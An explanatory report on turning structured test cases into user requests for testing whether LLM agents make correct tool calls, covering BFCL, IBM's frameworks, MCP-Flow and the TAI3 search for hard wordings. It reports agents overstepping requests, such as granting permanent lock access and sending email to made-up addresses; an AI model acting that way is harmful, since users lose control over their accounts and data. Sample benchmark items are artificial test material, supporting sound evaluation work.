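# Turning Structured Test Cases into User Requests to Test Whether an LLM Agent Understands Them

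## What a test case, a user request and a correct interpretation are

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user by letting a language model operate other software, such as a calendar, a ticketing system or a bank's payment service. The user writes in ordinary language, but the software accepts only structured commands with named fields, so the agent has to translate the request into a command. To measure how well it does this, testers need requests for which they already know the correct command. One way to get them is to take a machine-readable record of a correct command, often left over from testing the software itself, and write a request a user might make that should lead to that command. The rewriting needs care, because if the request gives away the answer or asks for something other than what the record contains, the agent's score no longer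 measures understanding.

### From a request to a tool call

Before an agent can use a piece of software, a developer has to describe it to the model as a *tool*. The *tool description* contains the tool's name, an explanation of what it does, and a schema, which formally lists its inputs (its *parameters*), the type of each, and sometimes a fixed set of allowed values. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the use of a tool into five steps. The application sends the model the user's request and the tool descriptions. The model returns a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its parameters. The application runs the code, since the model cannot, and sends the result back. The model then answers or makes further calls. For example, if the user asks "what is the weather in Paris?" and there is a tool named get_weather, the model calls it with Paris as the location.

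The agent does all its interpreting between the request and the call. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language benchmark of tool use, splits this interpreting into three decisions. The agent first decides whether the request needs a tool at all, then, if it does, whether this particular tool offers what the user wants, and, if so, whether it can build a valid call from what the request contains. The last decision yields either a set of parameter values or, when the request lacks a value that the tool requires, the symbol ⊥, for "no valid call". An early mistake undermines the later decisions, because well-chosen values are no use in a call to the wrong tool.

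An ordinary software test doesn't check whether a user's request is interpreted correctly. An application programming interface (API) lets one program send commands to another, and an API test sends a set of values directly through it and checks the reply. Such a test can show that a ticketing system accepts a priority of 3 and stores it correctly, but not that an agent knows to send a 3 when a user writes "high priority", because the test contains no user request. In *INTENTEST*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) attribute this gap to classical testing's assumption that inputs are already structured.

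A well-formed call is also weak evidence that the agent understood the request. OpenAI's strict mode makes the model's calls follow the schema, which rules out invented parameter names and text where a number belongs, but a call with the wrong Friday in its date field still follows the schema.

### The parts of a test

A *structured test case* is a machine-readable record of a tool, its parameter values and the outcome that counts as correct. The *expected call* is the tool call, including its parameter values, that the agent should make according to that record. The *utterance* is the natural-language request, worded as a user would say it, that the agent receives instead of the record. The *generator* is whatever produces the utterance, such as a model, a template or a person. The *scoring rule*, which software testers call the oracle, determines whether what the agent did matches the expected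 outcome.

A case from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark, has most of these parts. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the benchmark in a public collection of AI evaluations, reproduces the case in full. The utterance comes from someone playing a game in which a die lands on six 60% of the time. The player wants to know the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The tool takes a number of trials *n*, a number of successes *k* and a probability of success *p*, and the expected call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. The player never mentions trials or successes, so the agent has to recognize that a roll is a trial and a six is a success. It also has to convert 60% to 0.6, because the field takes a decimal number.

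In symbols, let *z* be the structured test case, *d* the tool description, and *c* the context that the agent receives with the request, such as today's date. With a generator *G*, an agent *A* and a scoring rule *S*, the test runs like this:

- The generator writes the utterance: *x* = *G*(*z*, *d*).
- The agent turns the utterance into a call: *z′* = *A*(*x*, *d*, *c*).
- The test passes if *S*(*z′*, *z*) = 1, meaning that the scoring rule accepts *z′* as equivalent to the expected call in *z*.

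An API test skips the generator and the agent and sends the values in *z* directly to the software.

Let *I*(*x*) be the set of calls that a competent person, knowing *d* and *c*, would accept as fulfilling the request *x*. Test logs don't contain this set. (Feng and colleagues use similar notation for the true intent behind a user's task.) For a request that the agent should carry out, the test is sound if the expected call belongs to *I*(*x*) and the scoring rule accepts every call in *I*(*x*) and no others. A test can fail to be sound because the generator wrote a request that the expected call doesn't fulfill, or because the scoring rule compares calls poorly and so rejects correct ones or accepts wrong ones.

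### A worked example

The following example is invented. An office has a ticketing tool with three required parameters: a subject in free text, a priority, and a date by which someone should resolve the problem. The schema defines priority 1 as low, 2 as medium and 3 as high, and it requires a date in year-month-day form, no earlier than today. The structured test case contains this expected call:

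`create_ticket(subject="Printer offline", priority=3, due_by="2026-12-11")`

The user makes the request on Monday 7 December 2026, and the agent receives that date as context. A generator could turn the case into either of these utterances:

- **Listing the parameters:** "Create a ticket with subject 'Printer offline', priority 3 and due_by 2026-12-11."
- **As a colleague might say it:** "The printer's offline. Can you open a high-priority ticket to have it fixed by Friday?"

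Both ask for the same ticket. With the list, the agent has to do little more than choose the tool and put each value in the field named next to it. It has to infer the value of every parameter from the colleague's version.

| Parameter | Expected value | The colleague's words | What the agent must infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| subject | "Printer offline" | "The printer's offline" | That the complaint is what the ticket is about, and how to put it as a short title |
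| priority | 3 | "high-priority" | That the schema codes high as 3 |
| due_by | "2026-12-11" | "by Friday" | That Friday is the deadline, which Friday the user means, and how to write its date |

The priority depends on the tool description. Some ticketing systems number their levels the other way round, with 1 as the most urgent, so an agent that assumes that order instead of reading the schema may well send a 1.

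The deadline "by Friday" depends on the day the user says it, so a test that doesn't specify that day has no correct answer. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about dates and times, therefore pairs phrases such as "the Monday after next" with an anchor date. Agents also often get dates and times wrong. *ProEvent* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act unprompted, includes a case in which the model Qwen3-32B failed to turn a weekday into a date. In tests by Xu and colleagues, time errors were the largest group of parameter errors for all five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and occurred in 8.0% to 10.4% of the requests that called for a tool. Newer models have since replaced those two, but for the models tested, a request that writes out the date removes the most common source of parameter errors.

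The subject has no single correct wording. A human reader would accept "Printer offline", "Printer is offline" or "Office printer not responding", so the scoring rule has to allow for such variation.

### The three correct responses

An agent can interpret a request correctly without making a call. Feng et al. say the agent should carry out a valid request, reject or warn about an invalid one, and ask the user when a request is underspecified, meaning it lacks information the call needs. Small changes to the colleague's message produce all three kinds of request.

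- **Valid:** "The printer's offline. Can you open a high-priority ticket to have it fixed by Friday?" The agent should create the ticket.
- **Invalid:** the same message with "by Friday 4 December". That day has passed, so the agent should point this out. *PACE* (2026), a study of hidden conflicts in user requests, applies a similar rule: a booking that resolves to a past date counts as invalid.
- **Underspecified:** "The printer's offline. Can you open a high-priority ticket?" The tool requires a deadline and the user has given none, so the agent should ask for one.

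Feng and colleagues illustrate how agents built on GPT-4o-mini go wrong in each situation, using a smart lock whose owner wants to let guests in. When asked to admit Tom for an hour the next morning, which was a valid request, the agent entered 29 February 2022, a date that does not exist. When asked for weekly recurring access, which the lock does not support, it granted permanent access. When asked for access "tomorrow" with no hours given, it granted access for the whole day. Checking only whether the agent produced a well-formed call might have missed the last two errors.

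When a request leaves out necessary information, agents commonly fail by guessing it. Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Tool use with Claude*, warns that a model asked "What's the weather?" without a location may fill in New York, and that its Opus models are much more likely to ask than its Sonnet models. A wrong guess can also remain in effect after the user corrects it. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who wanted to add a company's stock to a watchlist but didn't name the company. The agent assumed Apple and added it. When the user then named Zeta Corp, the agent added that too but didn't remove Apple. Models differ in how often they ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which ran each model through 100 sessions of underspecified office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked the user something in 52%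 of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

Researchers differ in how they classify an agent's response to missing information. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which concerns research agents, distinguishes between asking, stating an assumption and going ahead, and not noticing the gap. Under the three-response scheme, by contrast, an agent that files the printer ticket with the remark "I've assumed Friday" has failed, though many users would be happy with the result. It seems sensible to judge a stated assumption by how much harm it would do if wrong. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its set-up by treating actions that the agent can undo separately from those it cannot. A ticket's deadline is easy to change, for example, but a bank transfer may not be. Whichever rule the tester chooses belongs in the structured test case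 before the agent runs, as part of the outcome that counts as correct.

The scoring rule also has to cover the agent's message. Asking for the deadline, refusing outright and replying with something irrelevant all involve no tool call, so a rule based only on tool calls can't distinguish them.

### Three causes of failure, and the false pass

Suppose the printer test fails, and the actual call in the log differs from the expected one. The agent may have misread the request. For example, a user who writes "by Friday" on a Monday means the Friday of that week, so an agent that returns `due_by="2026-12-18"` has set the deadline a week late. In the notation above, *z′* lies outside *I*(*x*).

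But suppose the generator had written "by Friday of next week". An agent that returns 18 December has now understood the utterance, but it still fails because the utterance misstated the case, which puts the expected call outside *I*(*x*). Its call is identical to the one from the agent that misread. A tester can tell the two failures apart only by reading the utterance, and one who compares only the calls will blame the agent for the generator's mistakes.

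The mismatch can also come from an error in the record. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service task in which a user cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent answered $708, the correct total for the two that remained. The benchmark marked this answer wrong because its expected answer was the string "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights.

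The third possible cause is a scoring rule that rejects a valid answer. For example, if the agent gets the priority and the date right but writes "Printer is offline" as the subject, a rule that requires identical strings may mark the whole call wrong. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, say the field had no standard benchmark before theirs partly because it is hard to judge when a call is valid. Their method parses each call into a syntax tree and compares structure. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), which uses the benchmark, this allows for differences in argument order and formatting while enforcing types. It would reject a priority of "3" in quotation marks, which is reasonable if the software needs a number. But comparing structure cannot settle whether two differently worded subjects mean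 the same thing.

For that, testers use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate an agent's output. The judge that Xu and colleagues use accepts aliases and variant formats but treats time strictly, so a range of dates does not match a single date. When three people checked its verdicts, they confirmed every missed or spurious call it had reported, but only 88% to 93% of the parameter errors. Using a judge therefore avoids some wrong rejections but introduces some other wrong verdicts. For the printer ticket, it is sensible to compare the priority and date exactly and only the subject by meaning.

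Scoring errors are common enough to matter. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 496 results from four tool-calling benchmarks, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them. In some of these, the benchmark passed work that the experts rejected. In one case, a user asked to return two orders and the agent only transferred the user to a human. The benchmark passed the agent because the database had not changed and the scoring rule did not require a return.

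A pass can be false even when the scoring rule works perfectly. Given the utterance that lists the parameters, an agent can copy "3" and "2026-12-11" into the call without knowing that 3 means high or which day Friday is. The call is correct, so the test passes, but a short script that searched for the parameter names would pass too. *Leakage* is wording that lets the agent find the expected call by copying instead of interpreting. *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025), which turned API tests into requests at IBM, found that agents handled such lists relatively easily.

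Leakage can affect one parameter without affecting the others. The request "The printer's offline, high priority, due_by 2026-12-11" still tests whether the agent can read the priority scale, but not whether it understands dates. Copying is a problem only when users would normally express the value another way. A user who wants a message sent to a particular email address will type the address, and the agent should copy it exactly. But few people asking for a repair by Friday would write the date in the database's format, and hardly anyone would call it "due_by".

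## Systems that translate API test cases into requests

Companies that open their software to agents often already have API tests, or can generate them from the software's specification. In 2025 a team at IBM Research built a framework that turns these tests into requests and checks whether an agent makes the right API call for each one. This work produced the finding that agents easily handle listed parameters. The framework shows the simplest form of the conversion because it starts from a complete structured test case and uses that case as the answer key.

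### The IBM framework, step by step

The framework handles one API operation at a time:

1. It reads the API's specification, a machine-readable file that lists each operation, its parameters and their types.
2. It wraps the operation in a Python function and adds a tool description for the agent to read.
3. A language model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, makes up parameter values for the structured test cases. Some cases contain only the mandatory parameters, some contain all of them, and the rest contain a subset that a model chooses.
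4. A generator writes one utterance for each case.
5. An agent receives the utterance, along with the tool and others that resemble it (the team set this number at ten), and makes a call.
6. The framework compares the result with what the API returns when it receives the values in the case directly.

Suppose the printer-ticket tool also accepted an optional room number and phone number. The smallest test case would contain only a subject, a priority and a deadline. Another might add only the room number, and the largest would contain all five values.

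The similar tools in step 5 make the test harder, because an agent with only one tool can't pick the wrong one. Helpdesk software, for example, tends to have separate operations for creating, updating and listing tickets, with descriptions that share many words. The direct call in step 6 produces the correct reply, so nobody has to write it by hand, but it doesn't check whether the utterance asks for that reply.

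The team tried the framework on 88 APIs from three business applications:

| Application | Use | APIs | Most input parameters in one API | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshService | Ticketing | 14 | 16 | 134 |
| Dun and Bradstreet | Business data | 23 | 13 | 273 |
| Salesloft | Sales | 51 | 41 | 340 |

That makes 747 cases, or between eight and nine per API. The paper's current abstract gives a total of more than 2,400, but the breakdown by application covers 747. The agents ran on Mistral-Large and Llama-3.1-405B, which newer models have long overtaken, so the agents' success rates matter less than how the team built the tests.

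The choice of test cases already limits how natural the requests can be. A case that includes every parameter is an efficient way to test software, but the resulting request has to mention every value. One of the IBM requests asks the agent to update a staff record with twelve values in a single sentence, including a time zone, two phone numbers and the ID of the person's manager. Few people would write that, and a request that covered all the parameters of a 41-parameter API would be much less natural. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tools that change over time, also uses a prompt that calls for all parameters in some cases and only the required ones in others. The prompt adds numbers at the ends of their permitted ranges and strings at their length limits. These values are good for testing software, but a user is unlikely to write a problem description of exactly the maximum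 length.

The case types also leave out two of the three correct responses, asking and objecting. Cases built from a full set of mandatory parameters are all meant to produce valid requests, so the agent has no reason to ask or object. A tester could easily create an underspecified request by removing one mandatory value from a case before writing the utterance. The tester would also need to change the expected outcome from a call to a question.

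### A prompted generator and a fine-tuned one

The IBM team compared two generators. One was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct again, given the API specification and the test case's values in its prompt. The other was Granite-3B-Code-Base, a much smaller model that the team fine-tuned on examples of the task.

The team made its training examples by reversing function-calling data, which normally teaches a model to produce the correct call from a user's request. Here, the model learned to write the request from the call. In the die-rolling case from the Berkeley leaderboard, for example, the model would be given `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)` and learn to write the player's question. The team combined 400 simple APIs from that leaderboard, each with at most ten parameters, with 120 examples that people had put together for business software, which had more parameters each. They trained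 on 70% of this data and used the rest for validation and testing.

An LLM judge rated the utterances for fluency and for accuracy, which is close to what this report calls faithfulness. The prompted model was more faithful and the fine-tuned model more fluent. The two models also differed in size and family, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning itself reduces faithfulness. The fine-tuned model was smaller, and small models may make more mistakes with values however they are trained. Most of its training examples were also short, while the APIs it had to write for could have dozens of parameters.

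A stiff utterance tends to reveal the expected call, while one that drops a value can make a good agent fail. If the generator leaves out the printer ticket's deadline, for example, the expected call still includes 11 December, which is the wrong answer to an accidentally underspecified request.

Missing values are the easier of the two to catch, because the case lists everything the utterance should express. A tester can therefore use the more fluent generator and discard the utterances that left something out. The IBM team filtered for accuracy before comparing its two agents, and kept 629 cases. Filtering probably skews the sample, since a request with twenty values is more likely to lose one than a request with three. Among cases that passed a similar filter, the agents made more errors on the more fluent utterances, which suggests that the choice of generator affects the agents' scores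 as well as the style of the utterances.

### Bad values make bad requests

Neither generator can produce a sensible request from a test case whose values make no sense. One of the IBM requests for FreshService begins "I need to create a support ticket with a status of 302" and later includes a priority of 16. Web servers use the status code 302 to indicate that a page has temporarily moved, so the model that made up the values may have filled in the wrong kind of status. The priority of 16 is also implausible because few helpdesks use a priority scale that long.

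The bad value also leads to a poorly worded request. A generator with access to the schema can turn a priority of 3 into "high priority", but priority 16 has no everyday equivalent, so the generator has to copy the number and the agent only has to copy it back. If the ticketing system has no such level, a careful agent should say so instead of creating the ticket, but this test would count that as a failure.

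More fluent wording makes such problems harder to notice but doesn't fix them. The paper's example of a fluent request asks to update one person's contact details, but gives a private email address in the name of Jane Doe, a work address in the name of Alex McCaw, and the same number for two different phones. The sentences read well enough, but no single person is likely to have sent them. The twelve-value request has similar problems, with "Paris" as a location ID and what looks like a job posting number as the manager's ID.

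Sometimes it isn't clear whether the agent or the utterance is at fault. As an example of an agent choosing the wrong tool, the IBM paper describes one that was asked to "notify me for notes tagged as household" and updated a note instead of retrieving notes. Updating a note is wrong, but retrieving notes is arguably wrong too, because someone who asks to be notified usually wants an alert when something new arrives, not a list of what is already there.

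### Templates filled with real data

One way to avoid invented values is to take real ones from the live system. *ToolSmith* (Vakudavathu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), another IBM project, does this with a template. A language model reads the tool description and writes a sentence with placeholders, such as `<USERID>`, where the data should go. It then finds an API operation that can supply suitable data, writes a short program to fetch it, and puts the real values into the sentence. Real values are useful because a made-up user ID may have the right format and still return "no results found", in which case the tester learns nothing about the agent or the tool. If the tool changes something, ToolSmith queries the API again to confirm that the change took place. The paper leaves benchmarking to future work, so there are no figures yet on how much the real data helps.

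A template gives the tester more control than a free-writing model does. Each value appears exactly once, unaltered and in a known place, so the utterance can't drop the deadline or turn 16 into 60. Filling the same sentence with different values also isolates their effect. But every request from one template has the same structure, so an agent that handles one may handle them all for the same reason. Leaving values unaltered is also a weakness, because a date slot takes "2026-12-11" straight from the database. To get "by Friday" instead, the tester needs a rule that turns dates into phrases, and similar rules for priorities, currencies and anything else that people put into their own words.

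Real values can also be ones that no user knows. A template such as "Show me the open tickets of `<USERID>`" (an invented example) might yield "Show me the open tickets of u-48213". This is faithful and refers to a real person, but a colleague would ask for Maria's tickets and expect the agent to find her ID. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) concerns training agents on simulated software. Its task-writing prompt instructs the model to write each task as a user would say it to a personal assistant and to leave out anything the agent can look up through the APIs. The task must still be solvable with the tools provided. This brings the wording closer to ordinary speech, but the agent has to find the ID first, so a test of one call becomes a test of several and a failure takes more work to diagnose.

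### Sentences for chatbots

Before LLM agents became common, developers generated user sentences from API specifications to provide samples for the intent classifiers that older chatbots relied on. An *intent classifier* is a model that sorts each message into one of a fixed set of intents, such as "create ticket" or "list tickets", and it needs sample sentences for every intent. *Programming Bots by Synthesizing Natural Language Expressions into API Invocations* (Zamanirad, Benatallah and colleagues, 2017) describes BotBase, a system in which developers and users supplied the samples.

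*Natural Language Sentence Generation from API Specifications* (Huo, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) describes an IBM system that automates more of this, using specifications in the common OpenAPI format. The system can get a starting sentence from three sources. It can split an operation's name, such as `listProcessesInstances`, into words and build a sentence around the verb and noun. It can extract the main verb and its object from the written summary, here "Lists process instances." Or it can use sample sentences that the API's developer has added, such as "Show me process instances." Several language models then paraphrase the result. A filter removes paraphrases that have drifted too far from the original, and a selection step favours those that add new word sequences. A person can then pick the suitable ones.

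Huo and colleagues evaluated the system on three public collections of customer messages. They had no dataset of specifications with matching requests, so they used a few real messages per intent in place of specification text. The full system raised the classifier's accuracy by an average of 8.3 percentage points over training on those few messages alone. This is good evidence that the paraphrasing helps, but it doesn't show that it would work as well starting from a developer's summary.

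Paraphrases can stay too close to the original sentence to add useful variety. On one of the collections, a classifier trained on paraphrases of eight near-identical messages scored 36.1%, no better than the 36.6% it reached from a single message. With eight varied messages, it scored 74.0%. In another case, a model paraphrased "how soon can i get cards?" into more questions that began with "how soon", and the resulting classifier missed "how long will it take to deliver in US?", which has the same intent. A specification often supplies only one short description, so a test builder who paraphrases it twenty times may get twenty requests that all stay close to the developer's wording.

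A later version of the system used an LLM to write the utterances. In *Building Conversational Artifacts to Enable Digital Assistant for APIs and RPAs*, Bandlamudi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) had it generate 30 utterances for each API description, guided by twelve examples from human experts. They capped each utterance at 20 tokens, or roughly 15 words, which leaves little room for parameter values. The chatbot didn't need values in the utterance because it collected them afterwards with questions such as "What is the origin of the bus journey?" The LLM also wrote these questions, up to three for each parameter.

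These utterances can therefore test whether a system picks the right operation, but not whether it understands a phrase like "by Friday". Bandlamudi and colleagues also discarded utterances that were too unlike the API description. That makes sense for teaching a classifier what belongs to an intent, but in a test, a request that closely resembles the tool description lets the agent choose the tool by matching words. *MCP-Flow* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) instead discards requests that are too similar to the description, because they make the choice of tool trivial.

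### Writing the request first

MCP-Flow also works in reverse, writing the request before the expected call. It covers 11,536 tools on 1,166 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to software. For each tool, a model first writes five requests. A slot-filling step then checks whether each request contains every required parameter, generates any missing values and revises the request to include them. Two rounds of rewriting make the request more complex. GPT-4o then reads the request and writes the expected call. After filtering, Wang and colleagues had 68,733 pairs of requests and calls, which they use to train and test models.

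The advantage is that the request doesn't start as a list of values. But the answer key is now one model's reading of the request, which may be wrong or only one of several good readings. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on an answer key it had written, with ten tools to choose from, it picked the expected tool in 88.6% of cases on one test set but matched the whole expected call in only 58.8%. Writing the key was easier because GPT-4o saw only the correct tool, but choosing the wrong tool accounts for just over a quarter of the mismatches. Some of the rest may be real errors, and others may come from requests that allow more than one call, a problem that a case-first method avoids if the utterance is faithful to the case.

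*Live API-Bench* (2025) starts with questions that people wrote about databases, each already paired with a correct query in the database language SQL. It converts each query into a sequence of API calls, so the expected calls come from the SQL rather than from a model. But the method only works where someone has already collected such pairs, and questions about stored data don't cover requests to take an action, such as opening a ticket or unlocking a door.

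The invented requests below show how the printer ticket might come out under each method.

| Method | Possible request | What the method controls | What it can't readily vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | "I need a ticket with the subject Printer offline, a priority of 3 and a due date of 2026-12-11." | The values, which are in the prompt | Phrasing that follows the schema |
| Fine-tuned model | "The printer's offline, could you open a ticket to get it fixed by 11 December?" (The priority has gone missing.) | The style, which follows the training requests | Style beyond those requests |
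| Template with slots | "Open a priority 3 ticket about Printer offline, due 2026-12-11." | The exact form and place of every value | The sentence around the values |
| Chatbot sentence | "I'd like to open a ticket." | The operation | Values, since it has none |
| Request first | "Our printer's offline, can someone fix it this week?" | The wording, before any call exists | The expected deadline, which depends on how a model reads "this week" |

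### The conversion in 2026

IBM has since turned its method into open-source software. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of components for making agents more reliable, including one that generates test cases. According to ALTK's *Test Case Generation Component*, this component takes a tool written in Python and produces cases with all parameters, with only the mandatory ones, and with the mandatory ones plus some optional ones. It then writes an utterance for each case. A companion component, called Tool Validation in ALTK's *Boost AI agent performance with plug-and-play, framework-agnostic technology*, runs the agent on the utterances and sorts the agent's errors.

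Testers can address the status 302 problem by supplying their own parameter values, which the component uses to build its test cases. A company could provide real priority levels and plausible deadlines, and leave only the combinations and wording to the software. IBM scored the component on examples with the same composition as the small generator's fine-tuning data, so the scores may be weak evidence of how well the component works on a company's own APIs.

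Other recent systems work directly from the tool description, without a structured test case. *Agent Seer* (2026), by Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna at Apple, generates whole scenarios, including multi-turn conversations, on the premise that names, descriptions and parameter types contain enough information to make them realistic. The evaluation covers seven public MCP specifications. Its coherence score rates qualities such as logical flow and conciseness, which a scenario can have without resembling anything a user would ask.

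*HumanMCP* (2026) aims for variety instead. A generator writes requests for about 2,800 tools on 308 servers, and a critic reviews them. The paper argues that synthetic prompts are usually too uniform and tidy, which makes agents look better than they are. Its requests test whether a system can find the right tool among many, so each one needs only the tool's name as a label and doesn't have to express a set list of values. A tester who also wants to check whether the agent enters the right priority and date still needs an expected call for each request.

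## Systems that search for requests an agent will misread

The systems described so far write a request for each structured test case. If the agent handles that request correctly, the tester still doesn't know whether it would handle the same request worded differently. Feng and colleagues, whose smart-lock errors illustrated the three correct responses, built a system that searches for wordings the agent gets wrong. The system, first called IntenTest, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 as *TAI3*. TAI3 works from the tool description, so it doesn't need existing API tests.

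### One request for each class of values

TAI3 borrows a standard software testing method called *equivalence class partitioning*. Testers can't try every possible input, so they group inputs that the software should treat alike and try one from each group. For example, if a parameter takes a month as a number, 1 to 12 are valid, while 0 and 13 are not. Requests in ordinary language also need an underspecified class for values that are vague or missing, such as "last month" when the agent can't tell today's date. A language model defines the valid, invalid and underspecified classes for each parameter, then writes a plain request, called the *seed*, for every class.

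The smart lock's GrantGuestAccess operation takes the guests to admit, whether their access is permanent, and when it starts and ends. The start time in a request can be valid, illogical, or missing. Of the lock errors described earlier, the non-existent date for Tom's visit occurred with a valid start time, and the full day's access with a missing one. Sorting errors this way shows the tester whether an agent has trouble with dates or with asking for missing information.

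Each seed targets one parameter, which keeps the number of tests manageable. A bill-payment operation in the paper has five parameters with five classes each, so it needs 25 seeds, whereas testing every combination would take 3,125. But TAI3 can miss errors that depend on two values at once, such as an end time that falls before the start.

Some of the classes are based on the software's format rather than on what the user means. In the bill-payment example, the date 06/15/2025 counts as invalid because the field requires the format 2025-06-15. But the user's request is clear, and a good agent would convert the date and pay the bill. A test that expects a refusal or a warning would mark this agent wrong. The invalid category works better for values that no conversion can repair, such as 30 February or a negative payment.

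### Choosing the hardest wording

TAI3 then applies *intent-preserving mutation* to each seed, rewording the request to make it harder to interpret without changing what the user wants. A language model writes the rewordings, and a second prompt filters out those that conflict with the original intent. Running the agent on all of them would be slow, since a benchmark that Feng and colleagues cite measured between 4.9 and 26 seconds per action. TAI3 therefore ranks the rewordings and runs only the most promising. In the team's test of the ranking, TAI3 wrote 15 rewordings for each seed and ran five.

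The ranking uses a small language model, phi4-mini, as a cheap stand-in for the agent. Let *x′* be the reworded request, and let *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ be the intended action, split into tokens (words or parts of words). The score is

*s*(*x′*) = Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x′*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁), summed from *i* = 1 to *n*.

TAI3 computes the score by giving the small model the reworded request followed by the intended action, then recording the probability the model assigns to each token of the action given everything before it. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, which is the log-probability of the whole action. It is never above zero, and a lower score means the model assigns the intended action a lower probability.

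As an invented example, suppose the seed is "Let Tom in from 10 to 11 tomorrow morning", and only the date and the end time are uncertain. If the small model gives each of the two correct values a probability of 0.9, the score is 2 × log 0.9, or about −0.21. For "Tom's dropping by at 10 tomorrow and should be gone an hour later", the probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.5, which gives −0.92. TAI3 would choose the second wording, on the assumption that a request that confuses a small model is more likely to confuse a larger one. In support of this, the five lowest-scoring requests in the experiment exposed more errors than five chosen at random, and more than the last five from 15 rounds of rewriting.

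TAI3 also reuses strategies that have made the agent fail. With each rewording, the model describes its strategy in one sentence, such as hesitating between two allowed values, or splitting an amount across two sentences so that the agent has to add it up. If the agent then fails and the strategy is new, TAI3 stores it under the parameter's data type and the category of the request. Later rewordings draw on the three most relevant strategies. Strategies carried over fairly well between domains, but mostly not between data types. For example, a strategy that relies on addition is no use for a parameter that takes a list of names.

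### What the search found

Feng and colleagues tested TAI3 on 80 APIs with 233 parameters, drawn from finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work. They allowed five agent queries per class and measured the share of classes in which at least one exposed an error. The baseline was a simpler search in which the model analyzes why its last rewording failed to cause an error, then tries again.

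| Search method | Valid | Invalid | Underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection only | 55.6% | 56.7% | 58.4% |
| Self-reflection and ranking | 60.8% | 61.2% | 59.9% |
| Self-reflection and remembered strategies | 58.3% | 60.2% | 59.4% |
| Full TAI3 | 63.5% | 62.4% | 64.3% |

These percentages are the share of classes in which at least one of five requests produced an error, not the share of requests that failed. If every request had the same independent chance of failing, a chance of about 18% would produce an error in 63.5% of classes, and about 15% would produce one in 55.6%. TAI3 also selected these requests because they looked hard, so the agents probably fail less often on ordinary ones.

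Self-reflection alone exposed errors in more than half of the classes. Prompting a language model to write confusing requests is therefore enough to find most of the errors, and the ranking and the memory together add between 5.7 and 7.9 points. For underspecified requests, either one alone adds at most 1.5 points. The table doesn't show how much the results vary across repeated runs, so it's hard to tell whether the two must be combined to help with these requests or whether this is chance.

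The gains vary more between domains. Feng and colleagues write that the largest gain for valid requests was 15.5 points, in finance with Llama-3.1-8B, but their table shows a gain of 19.5 points in finance with GPT-4o-mini, from 41.5% to 61.0%. The smallest gain in the table is 0.7 points. Most of the logistics percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 41, the number of parameters in that domain, so a gain of 2.4 points there probably represents one extra class.

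Newer models have replaced all the ones in these experiments, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the team used to test whether TAI3 works on stronger agents. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current agents. The method may still be useful, since even an 8-billion-parameter model wrote requests that exposed errors in much larger models.

The team also entered some of the reworded requests by hand into two working products. The open-source Self-Operating Computer was asked to answer the user's unread emails. It replied to one the user had already read, telling the sender that the user had decided to stay with the company. Proxy, a commercial email assistant, was told to reply to Sarah's email with confidential financial projections, but it wrote a new message instead and sent it to a made-up address. A person would have little trouble understanding either request,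 so these are clearly the agents' errors.

### What existing benchmarks leave out

The classes can also be used to measure how much an existing benchmark covers. Feng and colleagues examined nine benchmarks and compared the two most relevant, ToolEmu and Agent-SafetyBench, with their own classes. ToolEmu has four test cases for GrantGuestAccess, which has 19 classes. Those test cases cover all four underspecified classes, but only one of the six valid classes and none of the nine invalid ones. They would not show, for example, whether the agent turns down a request for weekly access that the lock can't provide.

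More test cases don't necessarily mean more coverage. Agent-SafetyBench has 60 for sending an email, but they cover only four of the 35 classes. The comparison favours TAI3, because GPT-4o drew up the classes using TAI3's scheme, and TAI3 writes a request for every class by design. Agent-SafetyBench and ToolEmu were also designed mainly to test safety. Still, a tester would learn almost nothing from ToolEmu about whether an agent rejects impossible requests, because it has none for the operations compared.

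### When a harder request becomes an incomplete one

A rewording can become so vague that the agent no longer has enough information to act. One of the strategies TAI3 discovered, for travel bookings, is to replace a clearly stated travel class with vague terms that suggest greater comfort. As an invented example, suppose a booking tool accepts economy, premium economy, business and first class:

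- **Seed:** "Book me a business-class seat to Chicago on Friday."
- **Rewording:** "Book me a seat to Chicago on Friday, somewhere I can stretch out a bit."

Premium economy, business and first class all fit the second request, so the agent should ask which one the user wants. But the test still accepts only a business-class booking, so it fails an agent that asks and passes one that happens to guess right.

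The rewording prompt forbids any change of intent and requires that a person could still work out the meaning with careful thought. But the prompt also includes the expected value, so the model may overestimate how clear a hint is to someone who doesn't know the answer. The later check for consistency with the original intent can miss this problem, because a wish to stretch out is consistent with both business and first class. In the notation introduced earlier, *I*(*x′*) still contains the expected call, but it also contains others.

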